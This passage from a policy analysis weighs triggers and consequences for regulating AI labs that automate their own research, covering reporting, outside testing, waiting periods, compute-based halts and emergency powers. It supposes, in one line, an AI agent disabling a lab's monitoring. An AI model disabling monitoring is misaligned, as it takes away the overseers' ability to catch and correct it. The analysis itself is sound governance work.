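Suppose the automated lab uses 300,000 chips for research run by AI agents, and this crosses a threshold. A halt would leave those chips idle unless the company found another use for them. Under the if-then plan, the company might keep 100,000 on that research, use 100,000 to serve customers and use the rest for safety work. The plan would slow the riskiest activity without necessarily slowing innovation overall.

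There is also a political argument for it. People disagree about limits partly because they disagree about how far automation will go. Those who expect it to stall can accept a threshold they think no company will reach, and those who expect rapid acceleration get a plan in advance. Fist and colleagues fear that without a plan, a crisis could lead to crude measures such as a ban on data centres.

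The plan doesn't yet contain any thresholds, so nobody can say whether the automated lab has crossed one. The federal testing centre would develop them in guidelines, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators. Fist and colleagues give some examples, which they stress are only illustrative. One is a set rate of improvement from model to model. Another is an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption, and a third is a series of incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm. Only the first has much to do with the pace of research. The second is a capability trigger, and the third takes effect only after people have been harmed.

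A more serious objection is that the plan may not provide the information its trigger needs. Fist and colleagues would let companies choose whether to publish automation figures, so the company closest to a threshold would have the most reason to withhold them. They also want the testing centre to place staff inside the companies, which could solve the problem if the staff had full access.

The plan is meant as preparation. Fist and colleagues don't think automation justifies moving resources today, and crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving them. In its present form, the plan would work better as a way to agree on thresholds than as a law.

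### Matching the consequence to the evidence

The same evidence can justify requiring a report but not a halt. In the earlier example, a report was worthwhile if there were fewer than 50 false alarms for each dangerous system caught, and a halt if there were fewer than two. This means the chance that a flagged system is dangerous has to exceed about 2% for a report and 33% for a halt, so one trigger shouldn't bring every duty into force at once.

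| Consequence | Evidence needed first | Suitable trigger | Developers affected in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer's own figures | Compute, spending or declared distillation | Both labs, distiller |
| Reporting on automation | Spending and staff records | Company spending | Both labs, with extra reports from the automated lab |
| Outside testing | Nobody can rule the danger out | A quick capability test | Both labs, distiller |
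| Waiting period | A new model is much stronger and the developer plans to use it for research | A comparison with earlier models, plus access | Both labs |
| Halt | Substantial evidence of severe and imminent harm | No trigger by itself | Possibly the automated lab, depending on its safeguards |

Registration and reporting can rest on rough evidence because mistakes do little harm. ARI would require quarterly filings on automated research, including the share of compute that autonomous work uses and the share of its output that people examine. Developers would also have to file within four business days of a material change in automation. In the example, the automated lab would have to file in March, soon after it found that AI was making most of its changes without meaningful review. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which gives the lab less reason to avoid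 measuring its automation.

Outside testing needs a reason for suspicion but not proof, since the test is meant to find out whether the suspicion is correct. ARI would let a filing, an incident report or a whistleblower prompt an examination. The self-modification trigger is useful here even if it provides little information about weapons, because examiners can use it to find where human review has become limited.

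A waiting period is unusual because it barely burdens a harmless developer. If neither lab can use its new model for research for 90 days, the manual lab loses very little, since AI does only a small part of its research, while the automated lab loses much more. Because the burden falls mostly on the developers the rule is about, a regulator can impose a wait on weaker evidence than a delay of that length would seem to require.

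Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much difference these waits would make:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
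|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait is also based on generous assumptions: that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A law that covered only much stronger models would probably achieve less. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

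A halt needs the strongest evidence, but some proposals for international agreements would base one on compute alone. Koopmanschap and Barten list three that set one threshold for licensing or monitoring and a higher one for prohibition. The proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre would regulate training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27, while one by Scher would use 10^22 and 10^24. The automated lab would need a licence under the first two, but the third would prohibit its training. More training compute makes danger more likely, but it isn't evidence that a particular model is about to cause harm.

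ARI's emergency power has a separate standard of proof. Senior officials could immediately stop development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The automated lab might not meet that standard, even though it has set off all three triggers. Its test score of 70% doesn't show that its safeguards will fail, nor does its 60% share of unreviewed changes mean that any of them is dangerous. Evidence that an agent had disabled the lab's monitoring would make a much stronger case.

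The same blueprint also sets a lower standard for stopping work. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI's example of the right response is to stop development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. A disagreement is much easier to establish than imminent harm, so this provision could stop work far more often than the emergency power.

Anthropic's framework suggests another way to limit discretion. In one version, the agency could seek fines or block further deployments only for four listed violations. Three concern the process: the developer didn't complete the required reports, the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The agency could prove any of these without determining what the model can do. The fourth requires that the developer or the evaluator found a significant catastrophic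 risk. However, blocking a deployment might not stop the automated lab from using an existing model to build the next one, so a rule about self-improvement would have to count internal research use as deployment.
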